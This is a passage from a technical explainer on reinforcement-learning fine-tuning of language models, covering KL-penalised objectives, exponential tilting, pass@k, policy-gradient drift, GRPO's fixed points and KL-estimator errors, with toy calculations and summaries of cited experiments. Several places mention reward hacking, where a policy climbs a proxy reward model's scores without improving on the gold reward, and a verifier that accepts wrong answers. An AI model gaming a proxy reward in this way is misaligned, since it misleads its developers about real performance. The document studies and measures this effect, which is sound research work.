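Wu and colleagues also extend support preservation from the exact optimum to policy-gradient training. If the current policy gives a response zero probability, the response is never sampled, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. They conclude that its probability stays at zero after the update, and therefore that any response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability throughout training.

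A missing gradient term isn't enough to establish that conclusion. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each response, updates on other responses can't give an unsampled response any probability. But a neural network shares its parameters across responses, so updates on sampled responses also change the probabilities of unsampled ones. This matters most for rare responses. A network that learns a technique on easy prompts may become more likely to use it on a hard prompt, and a solution that was one in a million may become common enough to sample.

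A softmax model never meets the theorem's premise. Wu and colleagues derive a corollary that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as k goes to infinity. If both models give every response some probability, both pass@k limits are 1.

Exact zeros do appear when the sampling program discards unlikely tokens. Wu and colleagues tested their models with top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and removes the rest. If the most likely token has probability 0.96, the sampler removes every other token. If training lowers that probability to 0.90, the sampler keeps the second most likely token too. The sampled policy can therefore gain responses it could not previously produce, even though the underlying softmax probabilities were never zero.

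A second theorem bounds the probability of rare responses. Suppose a response has probability at most τ under the base model, and the current policy has a KL divergence of at most δ from the base model. Without a separate source of exploration, the theorem limits the response's probability after one tilt to e^(1/β)(τ + √(2δ)), in the notation used here. At β = 0.1, a divergence of only 0.01 nats puts this limit above 3,000, which doesn't restrict a probability. The closed form gives a more useful bound for tilting the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so the tilt can multiply a response's probability by at most e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million response can rise to at most about 2.2%.

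### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the policy they are training. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities of its current reference by exp(r/β), up to normalization. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(kr/β), where π_ref is the original reference. This is the tilted policy for a penalty of β/k.

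Two rounds at β = 1 raise the toy prompt's accuracy from 0.32 to 0.561 and then to 0.777, the same as one round at β = 0.5. E is still at zero, and A is still 15 times as likely as B. Resets alone therefore add no support. They can greatly expand the effective support, but so can a smaller β. One round at β = 0.1 raises the one-in-a-million response to 2.2%, so 16 samples contain it 29% of the time. A second round raises it to 99.8%. The first round is harder because training has to find the response while its probability is still one in a million.

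The identity fails if a round stops before reaching its optimum. Suppose the first round leaves A 990 times as likely as B. Resetting the reference then makes 990 to 1 the new reference ratio, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards 15 to 1.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) derives the same identity and reports an experiment in which resets and a smaller β had different results. The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train a second reward model, and the policy was trained on the second model's scores. The gold model also scored the final summaries, so the team could check whether the policy had improved on the gold reward or only on the second model's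 approximation of it.

They tried a range of values of β with a one-billion-parameter model, and none gave as high a gold score as resets did. The gold model rated that model's summaries higher than the reference summaries 62.2% of the time after standard GRPO and 78.1% of the time after GRPO with resets. Resets also clearly improved this rate for two of the other three models. The fourth model's rate was 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

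The methods earned different gold scores, so their policies differed, and at least one did not reach the tilted policy the identity describes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to the path training takes. After the reward levelled off in each round, continued training moved the model to a region where small changes in its parameters had less effect on the reward. The second reward model was also more accurate on the policy's outputs there. This explanation is plausible, but the fact that these quantities moved together in the reset runs does not establish that one caused the other. Resets also need many more gradient steps, and they do not always beat an ordinary KL penalty. On a separate instruction-following task, they did slightly better for the smallest model and worse for the two larger ones.

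### Exact tilting cannot lower pass@k

With a 0/1 reward, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β), which is always greater than 1. Accuracy therefore rises on every prompt where the reference policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and so does pass@k for every finite k. On a prompt where the reference policy has 1% accuracy, the tilt at β = 0.5 raises pass@16 from 15% to 68%.

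Each correct response also becomes more likely, so the chance of finding that particular response in a fixed number of samples rises. At β = 0.1, the chance of seeing B at least once in 16 samples from the toy prompt rises from 28% to 64%, even though A remains 15 times as common as B. The exact optimum therefore cannot lower pass@k on a prompt the developer optimised, so a fall means that the trained policy has departed from that optimum.

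An earlier version of *The Invisible Leash* argued that the tilt always reduces entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and that it could make rare correct responses unlikely enough to lower pass@k at large k. The entropy argument used an identity that holds for a uniform reference policy but not in general. The claim about rare responses can't be right for a 0/1 reward, because the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is at least 1.

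In a later version, Wu and colleagues prove that the exact tilt cannot lower pass@k at any k. They also give an example in which both entropy and accuracy rise. The reference policy gives a wrong response probability 0.9 and a correct one 0.1, and a ninefold weight on the correct response makes the two equally likely, raising accuracy from 10% to 50%. They further prove that, of all policies that reach a given accuracy above the reference policy's, the tilted policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Reaching 90% accuracy on the toy prompt requires a divergence of at least 0.74 nats, which the tilt achieves at β = 0.34.

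The guarantee applies only to the reward used in training and to samples drawn directly from the policy. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, the tilt raises the rate of accepted answers, but true accuracy may still fall. Sampling settings such as top-p change the policy after the tilt, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to them.

The guarantee also does not cover prompts left out of training, which usually include the benchmark problems. If algebra solves every training problem, the network may learn to start with algebra even on a held-out problem whose correct solutions all start with a diagram. If its accuracy on that problem falls from 5% to 1%, pass@64 falls from 96% to 47%, even if the policy matches the exact optimum on every training prompt. A drop in benchmark pass@k can therefore come from poor generalisation or incomplete optimisation, and only a test on the training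 prompts would distinguish them.

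## What changes when the KL penalty is removed?

Without the KL penalty, the objective is the expected reward. Every policy that gives only maximum-reward responses is optimal, even one that always gives response E to the toy prompt, so the objective doesn't determine which of these policies training will produce.

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches a single limit, the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct. Setting β to exactly zero is different because the outcome then depends on the starting policy and the update rule.

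### Who trains without a penalty

Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning, and that it is now disappearing from recipes for agents that use tools. The GLM-5 team removed it in 2026 "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. When Lambert and his co-workers tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they settled on β = 0. The open-source training library open-instruct, however, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

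In long tool-using sessions, the policy that generated a session may also no longer match the policy being trained, because the two run in parallel and on different software. Lambert considers this mismatch a more pressing problem for such agents than drift from the original model. In TMax, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five. Several newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies. This makes individual updates safer but doesn't pull the policy back towards the original model, so it doesn't determine which optimal policy training will reach.

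### Natural policy gradient

The effect of the update rule is easiest to see when the policy is a table with one logit for each response and we can compute every gradient exactly. A logit is an adjustable score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. It rescales the ordinary gradient using the Fisher information matrix, which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines from the gradients of log π. On a table, the result is very simple. Each update adds ηr(y) to the logit of response y, where η is the step size, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows. Starting from the reference policy, t updates give

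π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(ηt r(y))

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the tilted policy for β = 1/(ηt). With η = 1, one, two and ten steps on the toy prompt give the tilted policies for β = 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so A stays 15 times as likely as B throughout. Stopping early therefore has exactly the same effect as training to convergence with a penalty.

The odds of a wrong response shrink by a factor of e at each step, so accuracy approaches 1 exponentially fast. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) has a related result for sequences of decisions. When several policies are optimal, the continuous-time version of the method converges to a projection of the starting policy onto the set of optimal policies. For a single prompt, the formula above shows that this limit is the starting policy conditioned on the response being correct.

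Adding a penalty changes the speed and the stopping point but not the path. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, solve for every step of natural policy gradient with a KL penalty. In the notation used here, a run that starts from the reference policy multiplies its probabilities by exp(s r) and renormalises, with

s = [1 − (1 − ηβ)^t]/β

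provided ηβ is less than 1. At β = 0.1 and η = 1, ten steps give s = 6.5, compared with 10 when there is no penalty. The policy at that moment is the tilted policy for β = 0.154, and with more steps it approaches the one for β = 0.1.

Sampling makes this method noisy. To treat rare and common responses equally on average, the sampled update must divide each reward by the response's probability. With one sample per step from the toy prompt's reference policy, drawing B would raise its logit by 50η, and drawing A would raise its logit by 3.3η. Each logit gains η on average, but the variance is 49η² for B and 2.3η² for A. Wang and colleagues had to control this noise separately in their proof, because a rewarded response with very small probability can produce a huge update.

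### Plain policy gradient

The ordinary gradient has no such rescaling. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the change in each logit as

η π(y) (r(y) − J)

where J is the policy's expected reward, or its accuracy when rewards are 0 or 1. The factor π(y) makes the logit of a common response move faster than that of a rare one, even when both earn the same reward. Here is one step of size 1 on the toy prompt, where J starts at 0.32:

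| Response | Starting probability | Change in logit | After one plain step | After one natural step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.300 | +0.204 | 0.374 | 0.526 |
| B (correct) | 0.020 | +0.014 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| C (wrong) | 0.500 | −0.160 | 0.433 | 0.323 |
| D (wrong) | 0.180 | −0.058 | 0.173 | 0.116 |

A is now about 18 times as likely as B, up from 15. With very small steps, the logarithm of their ratio grows at the rate

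(π_A − π_B)(1 − J)

per unit of training time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The rate is positive whenever A is more common than B, so an initial imbalance between two equally good responses keeps growing.

Let u_y be the exponential of response y's logit, so that y's probability is u_y divided by the sum of u over all responses. In the limit of small steps, 1/u falls at the same rate for every correct response, so the difference 1/u_B − 1/u_A stays at its starting value of 1/0.02 − 1/0.30, or 46.7. This means u_A can grow without limit, but u_B can never exceed 1/46.7, or 0.0214. Since u_B starts at 0.02, it can barely grow, and B's probability must eventually fall as A takes a larger share.

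The same equations give the policy at any accuracy. The table compares plain policy gradient with natural policy gradient, which keeps the ratio at 15:1.

| Accuracy | A:B, plain | Probability of B, plain | Probability of B, natural | Training time, plain | Training time, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 15:1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 96:1 | 0.009 | 0.056 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 467:1 | 0.002 | 0.062 | 74 | 5.3 |
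| 99.9% | 2,170:1 | 0.0005 | 0.062 | 680 | 7.7 |

At 99% accuracy, 64 samples from the policy trained without the KL penalty would have only a 13% chance of including B, compared with 73% for the reference policy, even though B is correct and training never penalised it.

The ratio grows without limit, but more and more slowly, because its growth rate contains the factor 1 − J. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the gap between the expected reward and its maximum is at most a constant divided by t. If the best response is unique, they prove that the gap is also at least Δ²/(6t) for large t, where Δ is the difference in reward between the best response and the next best. Here A and B tie, so Δ is zero and the lower bound gives no information.

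When rewards are 0 or 1 and responses can tie, plain policy gradient with small steps raises the accuracy J at the rate Σ_y π(y)²(r(y) − J)², which is at most 2(1 − J)². The quantity 1/(1 − J) therefore grows by at most 2 per unit of time, so 1 − J cannot fall faster than about 1/(2t). The sum of terms proportional to 1/t grows without limit, though only as fast as log t. On the toy prompt, the ratio of A to B eventually grows as t^(2/3), so doubling it takes about 2.8 times as much training.

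The starting probabilities can also delay learning. Mei and colleagues simulated three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the probability of the second-best action grew first, and the policy needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from that action.

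With a penalty, the policy's long-run behavior doesn't depend on the starting logits. Mei and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which equals a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant. They prove that plain policy gradient then converges exponentially fast to the tilted policy for that reference from any starting logits.

### Does training find the nearest optimal policy?

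*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It presents a theorem that, for a 0/1 reward, policy gradient without a penalty converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. On the toy prompt, that policy keeps A 15 times as likely as B.

Their proof describes training as two alternating operations. One conditions the current policy on being correct, and the other fits a new policy to the result. The detailed version of the theorem makes these assumptions:

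- The set of possible responses is finite.
- The available policies form an exponential family, and each gives every response some probability.
- At least one available policy is always correct.
- Each fit is exact, or the fitting errors over the whole run have a finite sum.

The second and third assumptions conflict if taken literally, because a policy that gives every response some probability is sometimes wrong. The theorem makes sense if an always-correct policy is a limit that the available policies can approach.

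The fitting assumption explains the disagreement. For a tabular policy, one exact fit would give the conditioned reference policy. A lemma in the same paper shows that a policy-gradient update takes only one gradient step towards that fit. The error left after the step is at least 1 − J, the probability that the new policy is wrong. Under plain policy gradient, 1 − J falls no faster than about 1/(2t), so the sum of the errors diverges and the theorem doesn't apply. Under natural policy gradient, the errors shrink exponentially, so their sum is finite and the theorem's conclusion agrees with the formula for π_t above.

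The two end points also differ much less in KL divergence from the reference than in their ratios. Plain policy gradient approaches a policy that always gives A, whose divergence from the reference is 1.20 nats. The smallest divergence for an always-correct policy is 1.14 nats. KL(π||π_ref) averages over the trained policy's own responses, so dropping a rare correct response adds very little to it. Training can therefore stay near the original model, as Shenfeld and colleagues claim, and still lose B.

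Their experiments mainly support the claim about staying near the reference policy. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and compared GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. GRPO improved performance on the new task while barely changing scores on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing more of the model's earlier abilities.

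The team then tested whether this came from sampling the model's own responses or from penalising wrong ones. Training only on the model's own correct responses gave behaviour much like GRPO's. A method that used wrong responses, but none generated by the model itself, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The cause was therefore sampling from the model's own policy.

An experiment with handwritten digits addresses the question about A and B more directly. A small network had to name any digit of the same parity as the one in the image, so each image had several correct answers. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original policy caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the optimal policy nearest the original, since otherwise supervised training should have had little room to improve on it.

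### Finite samples and shared parameters

Real training estimates the gradient from samples. In a group of 16 responses to the toy prompt, B is absent 72% of the time. When B is absent, a tabular policy's logit for B doesn't change, because the advantages in a group add up to zero, while its logit for A usually rises. In the remaining groups, B's logit rises by a comparatively large amount. Averaged over many groups, the update has the same direction as the exact gradient and 15/16 of its size.

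Sampling also limits how far the drift goes. Once accuracy reaches 99%, all responses are correct in 85% of groups of 16, and those groups have no effect. Training on this prompt then nearly stops, although A may already be hundreds of times as likely as B.

In a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies every logit change for a prompt by the same factor, so a tabular policy follows the same path and A:B is still 96:1 at 90% accuracy. The factor grows as wrong responses become rare, so 1 − J falls like 1/t² instead of 1/t, and the imbalance develops sooner. The clipping in PPO and GRPO doesn't prevent the imbalance either, because it only limits how much one round of updates can change a probability, and it never takes effect if the steps are small enough.

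The table does not accurately describe a language model, which does not have a separate logit for each response. At the very least, responses with the same opening tokens share the logits for those tokens. Suppose again that A and C begin with "Let", B and D begin with "Since", and the table has one logit per next token. A plain step of size 1 makes "Since" less likely, because most responses that start with it are wrong. The step also makes B more likely after "Since", but not by enough to compensate, so B's overall probability falls from 0.0200 to 0.0192 even though B is correct. A becomes 19.7 times as likely as B.

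A neural network also shares parameters between responses that use similar methods, which can help rare responses. Suppose A and B are related, so that any change to one's logit moves the other's by half as much. The step of size 1 on whole responses then raises A's logit by 0.211 and B's by 0.116, and the ratio of A to B grows only to 16.5. A response that has never been sampled could gain 0.102 through the same kind of link to A, far more than the 0.014 that B gained on the original table. If B were instead related to the wrong response C, its logit would fall by 0.066.

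Training on other prompts could raise B faster than A if the method behind B solves many of them. The table analysis therefore identifies a bias towards common correct responses but can't predict a network's final policy. The same limitation applies to *RL's Razor*, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally fall outside their theorem's assumptions.

### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

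Keeping the penalty does not guarantee the tilted policy either, because training programs often compute its gradient incorrectly. They estimate KL(π||π_ref) from samples, usually with one of two formulas:

K1 = log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

K3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 − log [π_ref(y)/π(y)]

Both estimates equal the divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. Changing the policy changes the value of the estimate for each response and how often each response appears. Differentiating the estimate on a fixed set of samples captures only the change in value, so the resulting gradient is incomplete.

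*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating K1 gives a gradient that is zero on average, so the "penalty" only adds noise. Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of KL(π_ref||π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Tang and Munos consider even this an accident, because multiplying the variance-reducing term in K3 by any constant still gives a correct estimate of the divergence but scales the penalty by that constant. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct.

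With the divergence reversed, the best policy becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In small experiments where Tang and Munos could compute the exact answer, training with the differentiated K3 estimate converged to this policy and not to the tilted one.

GRPO uses K3 in this way, and its division by the standard deviation changes the outcome again. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for its fixed points, the policies that an update leaves unchanged. Leaving out clipping, they find

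π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the average normalised advantage of response y. For large groups, a(y) is (r(y) − J)/σ, with σ the standard deviation of the reward under the policy itself. The multiplier has the form 1/(1 − x), where the tilted policy has exp(x). The table shows the accuracy of the three optima at β = 0.5, with a 0/1 reward and large groups.

| Accuracy of the reference policy | Tilted policy | Reversed KL | GRPO's fixed point |
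|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (toy prompt) | 77.7% | 72.2% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 51.0% | 80.4% |

The largest differences are on hard prompts. When correct responses are rare, the intended penalty allows only a small improvement, whereas GRPO's fixed point has an accuracy of at least 1/(1 + β²), however rare they are. This minimum is 80% at β = 0.5 and 99.8% at GRPO's original coefficient of 0.04. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that at such small values the reward may largely determine the outcome. A training run still has to sample correct responses to reach this accuracy.

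With a 0/1 reward, both alternatives multiply the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor, so A remains 15 times as likely as B. On a single prompt, each alternative gives the same policy as tilting with some other β. GRPO's fixed point at β = 0.5 matches the tilted policy at β = 0.33 on the toy prompt and at β = 0.17 on the harder one, so no single β matches it across prompts. With graded rewards, there is generally no matching β even for one prompt.

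Vojnovic and Yun show that two changes together essentially restore the exponential tilt. One weights each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the sample. The other removes the division by the standard deviation.

Another error occurs in text generation, where many programs compute a separate penalty for each token and differentiate each one in isolation. An early token affects which later tokens the policy chooses, and so how far it later diverges from the reference. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating the penalties separately leaves out this effect, so it gives at best part of the gradient for the whole response.

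*A Comedy of Estimators* tested how much these errors matter by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. It used each formula in two ways, either subtracting the estimate from the reward or differentiating it as part of the loss.

| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct on average | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero on average | often unstable |
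| K3 | reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | loss | biased | stable |

The collapses have a plausible mathematical explanation. If we treat a response as a single choice, subtracting K3 from the reward penalises KL(π||π_ref) but rewards KL(π_ref||π). These two effects nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference policy. When it is further away, rewarding KL(π_ref||π) can make the policy stop giving responses that the reference policy gives often.

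Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for the Qwen model averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For the Llama model, it averaged 16% and 4%. The team attributes this advantage to the correct gradient. But the same β does not mean the same penalty strength in the two versions, and the team also found that larger values of β lowered performance, so some of the difference could come from penalty strength. A comparison at equal KL divergence would help separate this effect from that of the gradient.

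The team also trained models on samples from older copies of the policy, as large asynchronous runs do. With these samples, none of the four versions of the penalty has a correct gradient for whole responses. Even so, with β at only 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable on an arithmetic puzzle where runs without a penalty became unstable.

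## Do trained models look like reweighted base models?

On a prompt used in training, exact exponential reweighting cannot lower pass@k, and it keeps A 15 times as likely as B. Policy gradient without a KL penalty instead gradually shifts probability towards A.

That drift alone doesn't lower pass@k on the same prompt either. If the policy is a table with one logit per response, an unclipped GRPO update without a penalty raises the logits of sampled correct responses, lowers those of sampled wrong ones and leaves the rest unchanged. The total probability of correct responses therefore cannot fall, and pass@k on one prompt depends only on that total. So if pass@k falls on a training prompt, the most likely cause is training on other prompts that share the same parameters.

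### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions of them trained by GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets. They drew 128 or 1,024 samples per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Two models trained without a KL penalty, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition but also fell behind as k increased.

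The trained models solved mostly the same problems as their base models. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

These problems were not in the training set, so the crossing doesn't test the exact optimum directly. Some of the lead at k = 1 may also come from formatting, because the base models received no worked examples in the prompt and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical text. In a separate experiment on the MATH500 benchmark, GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.5% to 74.4%, but its pass@256 only from 96.2% to 97.2%. The exact tilt would also produce this pattern, because it raises accuracy most on problems the base model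 sometimes solves, and a pass@256 already near 100% has little room to rise.

### The training prompts

That experiment also measured performance on the training problems. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, with no KL penalty and eight responses per prompt, and held out another 821 problems from the same collection.

| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 |
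|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The crossing therefore appears on training prompts too. By step 450, the model's pass@256 had fallen by 2.9 points, a net loss of 58 problems. This loss is impossible under the exact tilt, and the tabular drift doesn't predict it either.

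The loss is small, however, and not every algorithm produced one. In a comparison of six algorithms that used the 150-step GRPO model, training pass@256 ranged from 65.5% to 67.7%. Reinforce++ had the highest figure, slightly above the base model's. The tests also sampled differently from training, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0 and with top-p at 0.95. Both settings concentrate the policy further, and the guarantee for the exact tilt covers only unmodified samples. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this on the benchmarks by raising the trained models' temperature until their entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still led at large k.

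Interference between prompts is a plausible cause of the loss. If each step used 128 prompts, 450 steps would give each problem about 230 sampled responses. A problem solved once in a thousand attempts would have only about a 21% chance of ever earning a reward, while updates on other problems kept changing the network. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a related effect on training questions, where concentrating probability on fewer responses to solved questions also reduced the variety of responses to unsolved ones.

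Later in training, between steps 150 and 450, training accuracy rose by 16 points but held-out accuracy rose by only 3, and held-out pass@256 fell by more than 4. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports the same pattern and calls it overtraining. Late updates made its models more reliable on the training problems without improving validation accuracy, and concentrated probability on fewer of the correct responses. This narrowing fits the way gradients drift without a KL penalty.

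One result fits neither account. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower than without it. The exact tilt at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^1000, so a penalty this weak should have almost no effect on the optimum.

### Which correct responses gain probability?

A direct test of the tilt has to track individual correct responses. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) did this in *Rewarding the Unlikely* with proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step and so rejects lucky guesses. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO for one pass over 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts per theorem and a KL coefficient of 0.02. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model's pass@k was clearly higher than the base model's for k up to 16, but lower at large k, up to 512.

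For the first 800 training theorems, He et al. ranked each group's proofs by their probability under the initial model, then checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. The more likely a correct proof was at the start, the more often its probability rose, and the probability of the least likely ones almost never did. They call this rank bias.

The exact tilt would have raised the probability of all these proofs. Plain policy gradient produces the observed pattern, as it did with B in the toy prompt. This is the closest match to the drift in any of these experiments. However, updates on the roughly 8,800 later theorems could also have lowered some probabilities.

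Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to 25%, with the largest reduction for the most likely proof in the group. Wrong proofs still receive zero. This changes the optimum as well as how training approaches it. If A received 0.75 and B received 1 in the toy prompt, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would make A only 1.2 times as likely as B. This ratio is only a rough guide because the rewards change when the proofs' ranking changes.

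A second remedy is to take more gradient steps on each batch. Once the likely proofs reach the clipping limit, further steps act on the unlikely ones. Each extra pass adds about 70 seconds to a batch that takes 120 seconds to generate and check.

Both remedies, combined with a higher KL coefficient of 0.10, improved pass@k at large k, though the unlikeliness reward slightly lowered it at k = 1 and 2. The untrained model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems within 32 attempts. During training, the model solved 7,860 with ordinary GRPO and 8,065 with both remedies. In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the combined method raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. On the standard miniF2F benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 49.2% to 50.6%.

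Raising the KL coefficient alone stopped the decline at large k but brought little improvement over the base model. On a training theorem, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would raise a success rate of 1 in 512 to about 98%. The penalty kept the model near the reference policy, but training didn't raise the probability of rare correct proofs as much as exact reweighting would.

### When one prompt's losses reach another

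Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, explain how a correct response can lose probability during training. They derive the optimal policy for a single group of G samples. This policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(N A/(βG)) and renormalises, where N is how often the response appears in the group and A is its normalised advantage. A response that doesn't appear is multiplied by 1, so even if it is correct, it loses probability whenever the normalising total exceeds 1.

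Suppose a group of 16 responses to the toy prompt contains A five times, C eight times and D three times. At the optimum for this group with β = 0.5, the probability of A rises from 0.30 to 0.65 and the probability of B falls from 0.020 to 0.017, although B is correct. A single gradient step moves the policy only part of the way to this optimum.

Fan and colleagues attribute this to small groups, but their formula has the same bias in large ones. As the group grows, N/G approaches the response's own probability, so common responses still receive a larger boost than rare ones. Even with infinitely many samples, the formula lowers B to 0.019. The same weighting by frequency causes the drift in plain policy gradient.

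In the example with 16 samples, total accuracy on the prompt rises from 32% to 66%, so pass@k rises as well. Losing B reduces coverage only if another prompt needs the method behind it. Fan and colleagues call this link between prompts semantic coupling. They illustrate it with a small classifier trained on feature vectors for Persian cats, where both "Cat" and "Persian" count as correct. In every run, the classifier ended up giving only one of the two labels, and larger groups only delayed this. Meanwhile, accuracy fell on Siamese cats, which were not in the training data, and it fell faster when their features were more like the Persians'. The collapse to one label is consistent with the drift, but the loss of accuracy on Siamese cats requires shared parameters.

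Their remedy gives more weight to correct responses on prompts where few samples succeed. They tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Average pass@8 was about two percentage points higher than with GRPO for each model (78.8% against 76.4% for the largest). The comparison leaves out the untrained models and stops at k = 8, so it doesn't show whether GRPO had lost coverage or whether the remedy restored it.

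Group size has a less obvious effect. *F-GRPO* found that groups of eight gave higher pass@1 but lower pass@256 than groups of two, on AIME 2025 and on an instruction-following benchmark. Yue and colleagues found higher pass@128 with groups of 32 than with groups of eight, although the 32-response run was shorter. Both results can be right. If a group contains both correct and wrong responses but not B, the update favours A and gives B no direct boost. On the toy prompt, the chance of this rises from 41% with groups of two to 80% with groups of eight, then falls to 52% with groups of 32 and 8% with groups of 128.

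If training concentrates a policy on a single kind of response, pass@k at large k can fall much more than it can rise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) models a policy that ends up giving either only correct or only wrong responses to a prompt. At a base success rate of 1%, pass@256 is already 92%, so the policy gains 8 points if it ends up always correct and loses 92 if it ends up always wrong. A few prompts that become always wrong can therefore lower average pass@256 even when many others improve and average accuracy rises.

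### Problems gained and lost

Average pass@k can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes, so Wu and colleagues counted, for each model, the questions that only the trained version solved and those that only its reference model solved. They used up to 8,192 samples per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some reasoning puzzles, but only 256 for OLMo-2.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
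|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Open Vision Reasoner-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 |

Some of this turnover is due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, two batches of 8,192 samples from it will disagree about the question 47% of the time. Chance alone makes gains and losses equally likely, so it could easily explain 23 losses against 16 gains, or 4 against 3, but not 175 against 48.

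The gains fit the exact tilt, which can greatly raise a success rate too small to show up in 8,192 attempts. The losses don't fit it, but most or all of these questions may have been absent from training, and the guarantee doesn't apply to questions the model wasn't trained on.

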